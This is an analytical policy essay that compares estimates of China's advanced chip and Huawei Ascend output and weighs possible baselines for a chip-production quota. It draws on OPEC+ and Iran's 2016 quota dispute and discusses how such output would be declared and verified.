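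Machines that deposit and etch films do much of the additional work in quadruple patterning. Industry sources told CSIS in December 2024 that SMIC had enough DUV lithography for 85,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and below. It was making only about 20,000 at 7 nm, because it was short of American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. An estimate of SMIC's potential output based only on the number of lithography machines it had bought would have been far too high.

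### The wafer estimates

SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed forecast, including an estimate of SMIC's capacity that it describes as conservative. The most ambitious targets are in the Nikkei report, which TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) dates to late February 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports figures that the bank UBS sent its clients. Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes a target for the end of 2025 that CSIS's sources also mentioned.

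| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Wafers per month | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | March 2025 | SMIC's output at 7 nm | About 20,000; target of 50,000 for the end of 2025 | Unnamed industry sources |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | The firm's own model |
| Nikkei, in KrASIA | February 2026 | China's output of "relatively advanced" chips | Under 20,000; target of 100,000 in one to two years; 500,000 more by 2030 | Two people; one for the 2030 target |
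| UBS, in Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | Capacity of "advanced" fabs, apparently 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 for 2025; 50,000–60,000 for 2026; target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 | Industry discussions |
| Reuters, in heise online | 2026 | Hua Hong's planned output at 7 nm | Several thousand by the end of 2026 | Unnamed sources |

Nikkei's report does not give a period for its 20,000 and 100,000 wafers. Tom's Hardware takes them as monthly, which must be right, since 20,000 a year would not cover Huawei's phones. Nikkei also gives output for today but "capacity" for 2030, and it classes anything at 10 nm or below as advanced.

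The UBS figures can be read in two ways, and the resulting totals differ by a factor of two. Tom's Hardware reads the 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month as China's existing capacity at 28 nm and below and concludes that SMIC's 7 nm lines must produce considerably less. But the UBS note describes a "combined capacity expansion", so the figures may be the amounts that fabs add each year. In that case, the fabs would have added capacity for 80,000 to 110,000 wafers a month over 2025 and 2026, which fits the bank's figure for 2027 much better.

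Patel and colleagues' figure is more than double Nikkei's. The difference between capacity and output seems to explain less of this gap than one might expect, because SMIC's accounts show little idle capacity. Eastland calculates that SMIC shipped the equivalent of 2.4 million 300 mm wafers of all kinds in the first half of 2026, or 400,000 a month. In the third quarter it used 97.3% of its capacity, so the whole company had idle capacity of only about 12,000 wafers a month. If SMIC had the advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, it must have been using at least 48,000 of it.

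Either advanced output grew very fast after February, or one of the estimates is wrong, or SMIC leaves unfinished lines out of its stated capacity. There is some evidence of unfinished lines. Early in 2026 SMIC's other co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key equipment in advance without the supporting machines, so that it "may not be able to form production lines this year". An estimate inferred from equipment purchases would include those machines, unlike one from a source inside a fab.

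Another way to check the estimates is to work backwards from finished products. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs. At the illustrative yields used earlier, one wafer provides enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs, so SMIC would need about 8,700 wafers a month. CSIS's sources said that a quarter of 910Cs fail in packaging, and if that applies to both chips, the number rises to 11,600. Forty million phone processors would take another 10,700 wafers a month. The total is about 22,000 a month, before counting chips for Cambricon and the other designers.

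This estimate is close to Nikkei's figure and well below 60,000, but it depends heavily on yield. If SMIC's yields were half as high, it would need about 45,000 wafers a month for the same products, and Patel and colleagues' estimate would look right. SMIC could also be starting more wafers than these products need and storing the dies until Huawei has memory for them.

The estimates can also be checked against how scarce SMIC's wafers are. Patel and colleagues argued that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips by the end of 2025. Nikkei's sources, however, described central and local governments deciding which designers get capacity, with Huawei first, followed by Cambricon and Alibaba. Liang and Li, in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (July 2026), described that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. Both accounts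 can be true if Huawei gets all the dies it can use and the others go short. Still, SMIC would have less need to ration capacity if it could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month, so the scarcity favours the lower estimates. Actual starts of 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month in 2026 would fit most of the evidence.

The targets deserve less weight than the estimates of present output. CSIS's sources reported a goal of 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but two months after that date Nikkei's sources put output below 20,000, no higher than CSIS's estimate from a year earlier. Reaching 100,000 would take another 80,000, while Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 in 2026 across all its processes. The figure of an extra 500,000 by 2030 comes from one person and exceeds SMIC's current monthly output on all processes, which is roughly 300,000 wafers of 300 mm. Nikkei's own sources doubted that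 production could expand so fast under so many equipment restrictions.

### What outsiders can observe

Taking a chip apart is the most reliable method but has the narrowest scope. A laboratory can determine which company made a die, on what process and at what density, but not how many dies the fab made or how many it threw away, because the faulty ones never reach the market. The July 2026 teardown of the Kirin 9030 established what N+3 can do but not its yield. For a chip such as the 910C, whose dies may come from two fabs, one or two samples also reveal little about the share from each.

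Equipment purchases indicate how much a country could produce. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. That much spending is hard to explain unless Huawei plans to run fabs, despite what it told the Financial Times. But the declared buyer of a machine is not always the company that ends up using it. According to CSIS passages quoted by Zafar, SiEn and Pensun told American suppliers that they would use their tools only for chips less advanced than 14 nm, then in early 2025 sold SMIC tools that it needed for its 7 nm line. Customs records would have listed the wrong buyer and the wrong process. Some machines can also be used for both older and more advanced chips. ASML is allowed to sell its NXT:1980 to many Chinese fabs for older processes, but the machine can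 also make 7 nm-class chips.

Satellite images are good evidence that a chip plant has been built, but they can't show whether it makes memory or logic chips, or whether its machines are running. The Financial Times compared pictures from 2022 and April 2025 and found three new semiconductor plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the newspaper found that SiCarrier and the memory maker SwaySure operate two of them, and attributed the third to Huawei. But sources told DIGITIMES that the supposed Huawei plant probably belonged to SwaySure as well.

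Company accounts are audited, but they don't show how many AI chips China makes. SMIC's utilisation was 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, and 97.3% in the third, but both figures cover all its processes together. Eastland notes that SMIC's third-quarter investment was less than half that of a year earlier, which hints at slower growth, though $13.2 billion of unfinished construction at the end of 2025 means more capacity is still on the way. Zhao credited AI demand for the record third quarter, but the products he named were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, as reported by Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. None of these would count as an AI chip under a production quota.

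No other figures for Chinese AI chips are as well documented as Cambricon's. Its annual report for 2025 states that it made 127,673 chips and sold 117,436. These totals include cheap chips for small devices, so Epoch AI used the revenue of each division to estimate that about 110,000 of the chips sold were data-centre accelerators. Cambricon publishes its totals because it is listed in Shanghai, while Huawei is not listed and has no such obligation.

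Nearly everything known about yields, targets and who gets which wafers comes from interviews. The sources are anonymous and few, and they may repeat one another. Yield estimates, for example, vary widely. CSIS's sources put the yield of SMIC's AI dies at about 20%, while Fortune (2025) noted that the Financial Times had reported 40% only weeks before. The bank Mizuho estimated around 30% for the Ascend 910C, according to TechNode (2025). With 80 dies on a wafer, these yields would give 16, 32 and 24 good dies respectively. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions, because CSIS's 20% counts only dies with unimpaired performance, and Huawei could sell some of the others in weaker versions of the chip.

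### Huawei's AI chips in 2025

On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing that Huawei's Ascend chip "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; see also Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Other estimates for the year are much higher.

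| Estimate | Chips in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | At most 200,000 | Ascend "production capacity" |
| Bloomberg, in Epoch AI | About 300,000 | Ascend 910C only |
| Mizuho, in TechNode | 700,000 | Shipments of all Ascend 910 models |
| Bernstein, in Epoch AI | 700,000 | 350,000 each of the 910B and 910C |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the 910C, with dies from both TSMC and SMIC |
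| Epoch AI | 800,000 | About 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C |

The two highest estimates, from SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI, are not independent. Epoch AI combined other analysts' figures for Huawei's chips and gave the most weight to SemiAnalysis because its work was the most detailed. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore no reason to be more confident in either.

Epoch AI suggests that Kessler may have counted only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. That count would be close to zero, because Huawei's chips in 2025 depended on foreign HBM. His figure of 200,000 is easier to explain if he counted chips with logic dies from SMIC. At CSIS's yields, 200,000 Ascend 910Cs would need about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of CSIS's estimate of SMIC's 7 nm output. That share is plausible, since Patel and colleagues say SMIC gave relatively little capacity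 to Ascend dies because smaller phone processors made better business sense. But they reject the 200,000 figure as "significantly off the mark", and Kessler never explained how his department had reached it.

A similar confusion affects the estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025 that McGuire attributed to SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues' figure for 2025 is 805,000. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and covers only the 910Cs that could be built with Chinese-made HBM.

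Dies and chips are also easy to confuse. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the matter, that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line. Each 910C has two dies, so treating the 1.6 million dies as chips would count every 910C twice.

Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on the total. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI processors in 2025, which is about $9,400 per chip for 800,000 chips or $37,500 per chip for 200,000. Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon sold its main accelerator, which has a third of a 910C's computing power, for about $8,500. At Cambricon's price per unit of computing power, Huawei's revenue would correspond to about 230,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the 530,000 that Epoch AI attributes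 to Huawei for the year. Huawei may charge less than Cambricon, and it may keep many chips for its own cloud business. Even so, the comparison suggests that 800,000 is near the top of the plausible range.

### Who publishes the numbers

Most of the published figures come from people with a position on export controls. Kessler's low number supported his department's claim that the controls were working, though he also warned Congress against "a false sense of security". Six months later, other officials in the same administration used a much higher one. White House estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" Ascend 910Cs in 2026 helped justify letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025). The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, opposed the sales and argued in the letter that China might be unable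 to make the 910C at scale "or even at all".

Writers who want the controls lifted also tend to favor high estimates. RealClearMarkets' *The Soaring Cost of America's Failed Export Strategy* (2025), an opinion article, put Huawei's 2025 output at over 800,000 chips, all made by SMIC, and predicted 5 million for 2026. The month before, Patel and colleagues had estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million in 2026 if it had HBM for every die, but their forecast, assuming no smuggling, was about 300,000. That forecast also looks wrong now, because they had dismissed cheaper memory as unsuitable for leading models and Huawei went on to design the Ascend 950PR around it. The 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026.

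An organization's position on the controls does not reliably predict whether its estimate is high or low. SemiAnalysis and CSIS both want stricter enforcement, and both warn that SMIC is expanding quickly. A high estimate can be used to argue that the controls have failed and should go, or that they have leaked and need tightening. Chinese companies also have mixed motives. Huawei wants customers to believe that it can deliver, but two days before Kessler testified, Chinese state media quoted Huawei's chief executive as saying that the United States exaggerated the company's achievements in AI chips. SMIC has good reason to say nothing, because evidence of progress at 7 nm invites further sanctions.

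If a production quota depended on past output, China would gain from a high estimate of its production and the United States from a low one. The White House would then have reason to drop its high figure and share Moolenaar's doubts.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's chips

The Ascend dies that TSMC made in Taiwan in 2023 and 2024 are the hardest case for any count. American rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so the 7 nm wafers went to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Epoch AI calls Sophgo a shell company and values the wafers at roughly $500 million. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, and the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

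Government officials told CSIS that Huawei had received more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC, while Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million. The higher figure is consistent with the order's value of $500 million. At TSMC's current average price of $8,940 a wafer, that would buy about 56,000 wafers, enough for 4.5 million dies. If 65% of them worked, a reasonable yield for a large die on a mature process, Huawei would have had 2.9 million working dies.

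TSMC's dies alone could have been enough for every Ascend chip that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Those chips contained about 2 million dies, based on Patel and colleagues' figures for 2025 and similar ones for 2024. If a quarter of the dies failed in packaging, Huawei needed about 2.7 million.

They probably weren't the only source, because SMIC was making Ascend dies throughout. But when TechInsights took apart samples of the 910C in October 2025, it found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Moolenaar concluded in his letter that Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China". A few samples can't support such a general claim, though nobody outside Huawei can say what proportion of the dies came from TSMC.

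China's output in 2025 therefore depends on the rule for assigning chips to countries. If a chip belongs to the country where a company finishes it, China made about 800,000 Ascends. If it belongs to the country where its logic die was made, TSMC's dies count toward Taiwan's output for 2023 and 2024, and China's 2025 total includes only the dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected those to be enough for almost 1.5 million chips, many of which would have to wait for memory. If every major part has to be Chinese, the total is close to zero. Counting by the designer's nationality would give China all of Huawei's chips, wherever their dies were made, and the United States everything TSMC makes for Nvidia.

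The problem should shrink with time. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to use up its TSMC dies by about June 2026, and the newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. A count for 2025 would include an unknown number of dies that Huawei obtained in breach of American law, but by 2027 almost all the dies counted would come from Chinese fabs.

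## Which baseline would set China's share

Once negotiators had agreed which dies count as Chinese, they would still have to choose a baseline for China's quota. They could use what China made in a recent year, what it can make now, what it could make once planned fabs open, or what it could have made without export controls. They could instead base the quota on need.

### Five baselines

A recent-output baseline is the average number of wafers that Chinese fabs started each month on 7 nm-class or denser processes over a fixed period, such as 2026. Negotiators could instead count finished chips or their computing power. All three measure past output, so records should exist.

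Installed capacity is the number of wafers those fabs could start each month with the machines they already have. The definition needs a deadline, because nearly any fab can raise its output given enough time. OPEC+, which consists of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and allies such as Russia, uses a deadline for oil. In November 2025 it decided to base its members' 2027 production targets on their capacity. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) explains that this means the highest output a country can reach within 90 days and then sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance. A similar rule for chips would leave out the equipment that SMIC bought in advance, unless SMIC could get the missing machines and finish the lines within 90 days.

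A planned-capacity baseline adds fabs that are under construction or in official plans. Negotiators would probably accept half-built fabs more readily than planned ones, which may not yet have a building or tool orders. Oil producers have tried this as well. The Reuters analyst John Kemp wrote in 2016 that Russia had previously wanted its cuts measured from a level that included the next year's expected growth, which would have turned a cut into a freeze. The weakness of a planned-capacity baseline is that every country would announce more fabs before the talks began.

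The counterfactual baseline, which nobody can observe, is the capacity China would have today if the United States and its allies had never restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment.

A need-based share could follow population, the size of the economy or domestic demand for AI chips. China has about 17% of the world's people and a similar share of the world economy at market exchange rates. Demand is harder to use because Chinese companies' current purchases reflect the controls, and what they would like to buy is another counterfactual. Negotiators could instead use the computing power already installed in each country, but that would favour the United States, which had more than 70% of the world's total according to Patel and colleagues in September 2025. Countries do argue from need in quota talks. Iraq, for example, has long complained that OPEC's limits leave it too little money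 for reconstruction, according to bank analysts quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*.

### The shares in wafers

Suppose an agreement allots the rest of the world 400,000 advanced wafers a month. If China's quota is C wafers a month, its share of the total is C / (C + 400,000). The table applies this formula to three of the baselines.

| Baseline | Chinese wafers per month | Share if China keeps them all | Share if China takes the same cut as others |
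|---|---|---|---|
| Recent output | 20,000 | 5% | 2% |
| Installed capacity | 60,000 | 13% | 5% |
| Planned capacity | 100,000 | 20% | 9% |

The 400,000 figure is an assumption. The Chinese numbers are rounded from the estimates in the previous section: Nikkei's figure for early 2026, Patel and colleagues' forecast of capacity for 2026, and the target that Nikkei's sources gave for one to two years later. The first two differ mostly because the sources disagree, so an inspector with access to SMIC's records would probably find output and installed capacity much closer together.

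The last column depends on how much the rest of the world can make now. The chip industry association SEMI put world capacity at 7 nm and below at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 and expected 1.4 million in 2028. Steady growth between the two would give about 1.1 million in 2026, or roughly 1.05 million without China. An allotment of 400,000 for the rest of the world would therefore be a cut of about 62%. TSMC's two newest processes could take up most of that allotment, since TrendForce reported that they could exceed 260,000 wafer starts a month by early in the fourth quarter.

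If China's share were frozen, it would take the same 62% cut as everyone else. From a baseline of 20,000 wafers a month, it could then start only about 7,600. The 5% in the third column is much better for China because it exempts China from the cut. So two governments could agree on a baseline of 20,000 and still disagree widely about the quota if they disagree about whether China must cut its output too.

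If China's share were based on population, it would get 17% of the total. Its quota would then be about 82,000 wafers a month, probably at least twice what its fabs start now. The excess would be similar in computing power. If Nvidia's output also fell by 62%, from 23 million H100-equivalents to about 8.8 million, China would need 1.8 million to have 17% of the combined total, which is twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A quota that large would not limit Chinese production at first.

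All of these wafer figures include phone processors and other non-AI chips. If negotiators counted only AI wafers, the choice of year would change the rest of the world's baseline too. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), as reported by The Decoder, estimates that AI accounts for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will account for 86% in 2027. Moving the base year from 2026 to 2027 would raise TSMC's AI baseline on that process by over 40%, even if the total number of wafers stayed the same. China's AI output would have to grow as fast to keep its share from falling.

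### China without the controls

Beijing has a straightforward argument for the counterfactual baseline. China's output is low partly because other governments set out to keep it low, and a quota based on that output would make the effect of their efforts permanent. But it is hard to estimate how much China would have produced without those efforts.

To estimate what China would have produced without the controls, an estimator would have to decide how many EUV machines ASML would have sold to China since 2019, how soon they would have been working, what yields they would have reached, and whether Chinese companies would have built the fabs at all. Huawei could have its chips made by TSMC until 2020. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese phone makers that still have this option, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, use it. Huawei began spending billions on chipmaking tools only after it lost access to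 TSMC. Without the controls, Chinese companies would surely have more AI chips than they do now, but many of those chips would come from Taiwan. Because the quota would divide production, the baseline depends on how much China itself would make, which could be more or less than it makes now.

If Chinese designers had been free to buy Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), less would have been left for other buyers. Nvidia takes about half the world's supply in Epoch AI's model for 2026, so an estimate of China's chip output in that scenario also has to include an estimate of Nvidia's.

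The closest published estimate covers only part of this. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make over 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for every die but SMIC still lacked the equipment that the controls deny it. That is 17 times their own forecast without foreign HBM, but only a little over 3 times Epoch AI's newer estimate of Huawei's output, so even the effect of the memory shortage is uncertain.

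An independent assessor would not settle the matter, judging by the trouble OPEC+ has had with the much easier task of measuring existing oil capacity. It hired an American consulting firm, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, which put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Iraq says it can produce 5.2 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Hürriyet Daily News, which gives the firm's figure as 5 million. This disagreement over 4% to 6% of Iraq's capacity was enough to stop the group from adopting the new baselines on 29 November 2026. The decision has moved to June 2027 unless market conditions permit an earlier one. Published estimates of China's existing advanced chip capacity differ by far more than 6%, and a counterfactual baseline would also require guesses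 about the past seven years.

The parties have reason to be stubborn about such numbers. The United Arab Emirates left OPEC in 2026 over quotas that conflicted with its plans to expand, and Angola left in 2024 after receiving a lower target than it had asked for.

Washington would object to a counterfactual baseline even if someone could calculate it. American officials justify the export controls as a security measure. A quota that compensated China for the controls would imply that they were an injury, and it would grant China by treaty the share of production that they are meant to prevent. China could also use the quota to demand chipmaking equipment, arguing that a quota is worthless without the machines to fill it. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, every sale of that equipment would need American consent, so China could repeat the argument each time the United States refused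 a sale.

Still, a larger quota would not raise China's output if China lacked the machines to use it. With a quota of 100,000 wafers a month and machines for 40,000, China could make only 40,000. The United States could in theory accept a generous quota and keep the equipment controls, giving up little in the short term. Chinese negotiators would notice this too, and would probably value a larger quota mainly for the machines it might help them get.

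### What recent output leaves out and includes

Export controls have distorted China's recent output in both directions, so it is not a neutral baseline, even though using it would avoid hypothetical questions. The controls have held down SMIC's capacity and yields, while stockpiled and smuggled foreign parts raise Huawei's output until they run out.

Chips that depend on foreign HBM greatly inflate Huawei's share in 2026, and they distorted it even more in 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, of which about 380,000 depend on foreign HBM. Counting only Nvidia and Huawei, Huawei's share is 3.7% with those chips and 2.1% without them.

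American negotiators would want to subtract these chips. They would have a good case for those made with smuggled memory, since a treaty should not reward evasion with a larger quota. The case is weaker for chips made with stockpiled memory. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks of HBM directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 controls. Those sales defeated the purpose of the rule but came before the deadline for complying with it. China could point out that Nvidia's chips contain Taiwanese dies and mostly Korean memory, and that nobody proposes to subtract those. The better argument for an adjustment is that Huawei can't repeat this part of its output. OPEC's requirement that a country be able to sustain its production for a year would exclude chips made from a dwindling stockpile, wherever the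 parts came from.

A baseline measured in wafers avoids the problem. Foreign memory does not add to SMIC's wafer starts, and the dies TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 were not part of Chinese wafer output. The only remaining distortion would be that export controls lower China's baseline, so American negotiators have some reason to accept wafers and Chinese negotiators have some reason to ask for a correction.

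The unit also affects which baseline year would suit China. A later year is probably better if the limit is set in wafers, because Patel and colleagues expect SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by a third in 2027, while SEMI expects world capacity to grow by about 14% a year. A later year could be worse if the limit is set in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The real share should be higher, because the estimate leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with cheaper memory, such as the Ascend 950PR. But China's share of computing power may still be larger in 2026, when the last of the foreign stockpile inflates it, than in any later year this decade.

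### Iran and OPEC in 2016

Iran faced a similar problem in 2016, when other oil producers wanted it to freeze output that sanctions had reduced. The United States and other powers had lifted many of their sanctions on 16 January, in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. A month later, a group of producers began working on a deal to hold output at January levels until October.

The table shows Iran's production alongside what others proposed and what Iran demanded. The figures up to January 2016 are OPEC's, as reported in MEED's *Opec production drops as sharp decline in Iraqi output offsets resurgence*.

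| Iranian crude oil | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Output in 2011, before the tighter sanctions | 3.70 |
| Output in 2012 | 2.70 |
| Output in 2015 | 2.84 |
| Output in January 2016, the proposed freeze level | 2.94 |
| Level an Iranian official demanded before any freeze | 4.20 |
| Output in October 2016, outside estimates | 3.69 |
| Output in October 2016, Iran's own report | about 3.92 |
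| Limit in the November 2016 agreement | 3.80 |

Iran refused to take part. Its oil minister, Bijan Zanganeh, said that a freeze would amount to "a voluntary acceptance of sanctions" (The Guardian Nigeria, *Iran says oil production freeze would prolong sanctions*) and that Iran would not give up its "historic production quota" (DW, *OPEC members fail to agree on production freeze*). Another official, Mehdi Hosseini, said Iran had produced about 4.2 million barrels a day before the sanctions and would consider nothing less (Fox News, 2016). That was half a million barrels a day more than OPEC's figure for 2011, so even a baseline from the recent past was open to dispute.

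About 18 countries met in Doha in April 2016 to approve the oil output freeze, but Iran stayed away. The deal collapsed after Saudi Arabia insisted that every OPEC member join, according to Fortune's *Saudi Demands on Iran Kill Oil Output Freeze Deal* (2016). Russia's oil minister called the Saudi demand unreasonable. With oil prices still low, Saudi Arabia softened its position in September, and OPEC agreed on a range for total output but postponed deciding each country's share until November (Fortune, 2016).

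Iran used the delay to produce more. Its output rose by a quarter between January and October, by outside estimates. Just before the final talks, Iran reported an increase of 210,000 barrels a day for October, while outside sources put the increase at 27,500, according to Oil & Gas 360. The same article quoted a bank's view that Donald Trump's election in November might make Iran more willing to settle, because he had threatened to scrap the nuclear deal.

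The agreement of 30 November cut most members' output by about 4.5% from its October level, with Saudi Arabia cutting 486,000 barrels a day. Kemp explained that OPEC measured Iran's cut from 3.975 million barrels a day, the country's peak in mid-2005. Subtracting 178,000 gave a limit of 3.797 million, which was 107,000 above Iran's October output by outside estimates, though an OPEC handout gave the increase as 90,000. Against Iran's own October figure, however, the limit was a cut of 123,000, as UPI (2016) reported. Saudi Arabia could say that Iran had accepted a cut, while Iran could say that OPEC had respected its place in the market before sanctions. Members of Iran's parliament signed a letter of appreciation, and Majidyar (2016), in *Iran Welcomes OPEC Deal as Major Victory*, noted that the limit almost matched Iran's output before the sanctions.

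Chinese officials could use Zanganeh's argument nearly word for word, but the 2016 formula would be much harder to apply to China. Iran's reference level was only 8% above its October output, which was enough to give it an increase because the general cut was so small. With a cut of 62%, China would need a reference level of about 52,500 wafers a month just to keep making 20,000. China also has no earlier peak to restore, as Iran had from 2005, because SMIC's first known 7 nm line opened after the company had gone on the Entity List.

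Sanctions on Iran had also been eased before the talks, and it could recover most of its lost output within months by reopening existing wells. It therefore lost little by refusing a freeze, and the other producers knew this. The controls on China are still in force and have recently become tighter. China has to build its fabs and equip them with tools that it often can't buy, so a year of delay would gain it less than it gained Iran, and the gain would be less predictable.

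The parties' interests also differ. Oil producers cut output to raise prices, and the price of Brent crude rose by almost 10% on the day of the agreement, which compensated Iran for accepting a limit. China wants AI chips mainly to use them, so higher prices would do little to compensate it. The United States had imposed the most important sanctions on Iran but had no seat in OPEC, whereas it leads the chip controls and would also be negotiating China's quota.

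OPEC+ treated Iran less generously in 2025, when American sanctions were back in force. Argus Media reported that Iran's baseline for 2027 would be its average output from August to October 2026, while consultants would assess the capacity of the other members. A firm from outside the United States would assess Russia and Venezuela. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran three months after that decision, in the same year as the baseline months. The baseline may not matter much in practice, because OPEC+ had exempted Iran from its cuts since late 2018. China would have no such exemption under a cap meant to cover every producer.

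## Declaring past output and having it checked

A baseline built on output or capacity needs a figure for China's, and outside estimates vary too widely to provide one. China would have to declare what its fabs make and let someone check it. Declaring high output would earn China a larger quota, but it would also show Washington which fabs and suppliers to act against.

### The disclosure problem

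Suppose China has a line that starts 4,000 advanced wafers a month, roughly what Hua Hong plans for the end of 2026. If the agreement cut every producer's output by 62%, declaring the line would add about 1,500 wafers a month to China's quota. If the agreement exempted China from the cut, declaring the line would add all 4,000.

To prove that the line exists, China would have to show inspectors the machines. Each machine has a serial number that its maker could use to trace the original buyer, which would put some suppliers at legal risk. BIS (2026) announced in February that the American toolmaker Applied Materials would pay about $252 million for sending ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, to China through its Korean subsidiary without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most the law allows. The order names SMIC as the buyer and covers 56 shipments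 or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022.

SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, so it has less to lose from exposure than its suppliers and the newer fabs. In April 2026, a month after Reuters reported on Hua Hong's 7 nm-class work, the US Commerce Department ordered toolmakers to halt some shipments to two Hua Hong plants, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. Hua Hong's website says one of them, Fab 6, is for 28 and 22 nm chips. It does not mention the other, which sources believed was under construction. A formal declaration would give the US government much better information than it had then.

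China could leave such a production line out of its declaration. Its suppliers would be safe for now, but its quota would be smaller, and the line would violate the agreement as soon as the agreement took effect. China would then have to close the line, convert it to making older chips, or hide it from inspectors for years.

The risk to China of declaring its past output depends on whether the agreement lasts. If the agreement cut production deeply, many of China's advanced machines would stand idle, so a fab that lost access to American parts could pass its work to another fab. But if the talks failed after China had handed over its lists, China would have no quota and Washington would have a guide to its supply chain. Beijing would probably want to give a single total before signing and the details afterwards, but Washington would want the details before it agreed to a baseline.

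China might also overstate its past output. Astakhova and colleagues reported that when consultants assessed the capacity of OPEC+ members in 2026, Kazakhstan joined Iraq in complaining that its figure was too low. A Chinese fab would have the same reason to claim a high figure for the base year. Once the quota applied, the fab would gain by underreporting, so inspectors would have to look for overstatement in the base year and understatement in every year after that.

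### A promise not to penalise past purchases

The United States could promise not to punish anyone for purchases made before a fixed date and listed in the declaration. A fab could then claim quota for a machine without exposing the seller to a fine. The promise would have to cover sellers as well as buyers, because fabs have good reason to protect the suppliers they rely on for parts.

That promise would not have helped Hua Hong, because the letters of April 2026 imposed new licensing requirements on future shipments rather than punishing past ones. Advanced fabs need a steady supply of spare parts and servicing, so China would also want an assurance that Washington would not use the declarations to choose its next targets. That would be close to promising continued supply, a much larger concession than forgiveness.

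American officials would object even to forgiveness. Fabs that had evaded the controls would get a larger quota as a result, and toolmakers that had refused illegal orders would have lost the business for nothing. Washington could forgive the purchases but exclude those machines' output from the baseline, but then China would gain nothing by declaring the machines, and its declaration would again be incomplete. Officials would also worry that buyers would expect a second amnesty and keep smuggling. A cut-off date before the offer became public would at least exclude purchases made in anticipation of the first amnesty.

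Beijing would doubt that the promise would last, because Washington can hold back penalties and impose them later. In June 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had paused plans to put DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies on the Entity List, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek、長鑫存儲逃過一劫？* (2026) ("Have DeepSeek and CXMT had a narrow escape?"). Officials had prepared those listings the year before and could still publish them. Several departments would also have to keep the promise. Commerce and Justice have both investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, while looking for firms that divert Nvidia chips to China, and the administration is divided over how to regulate chip sales, as ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reported.

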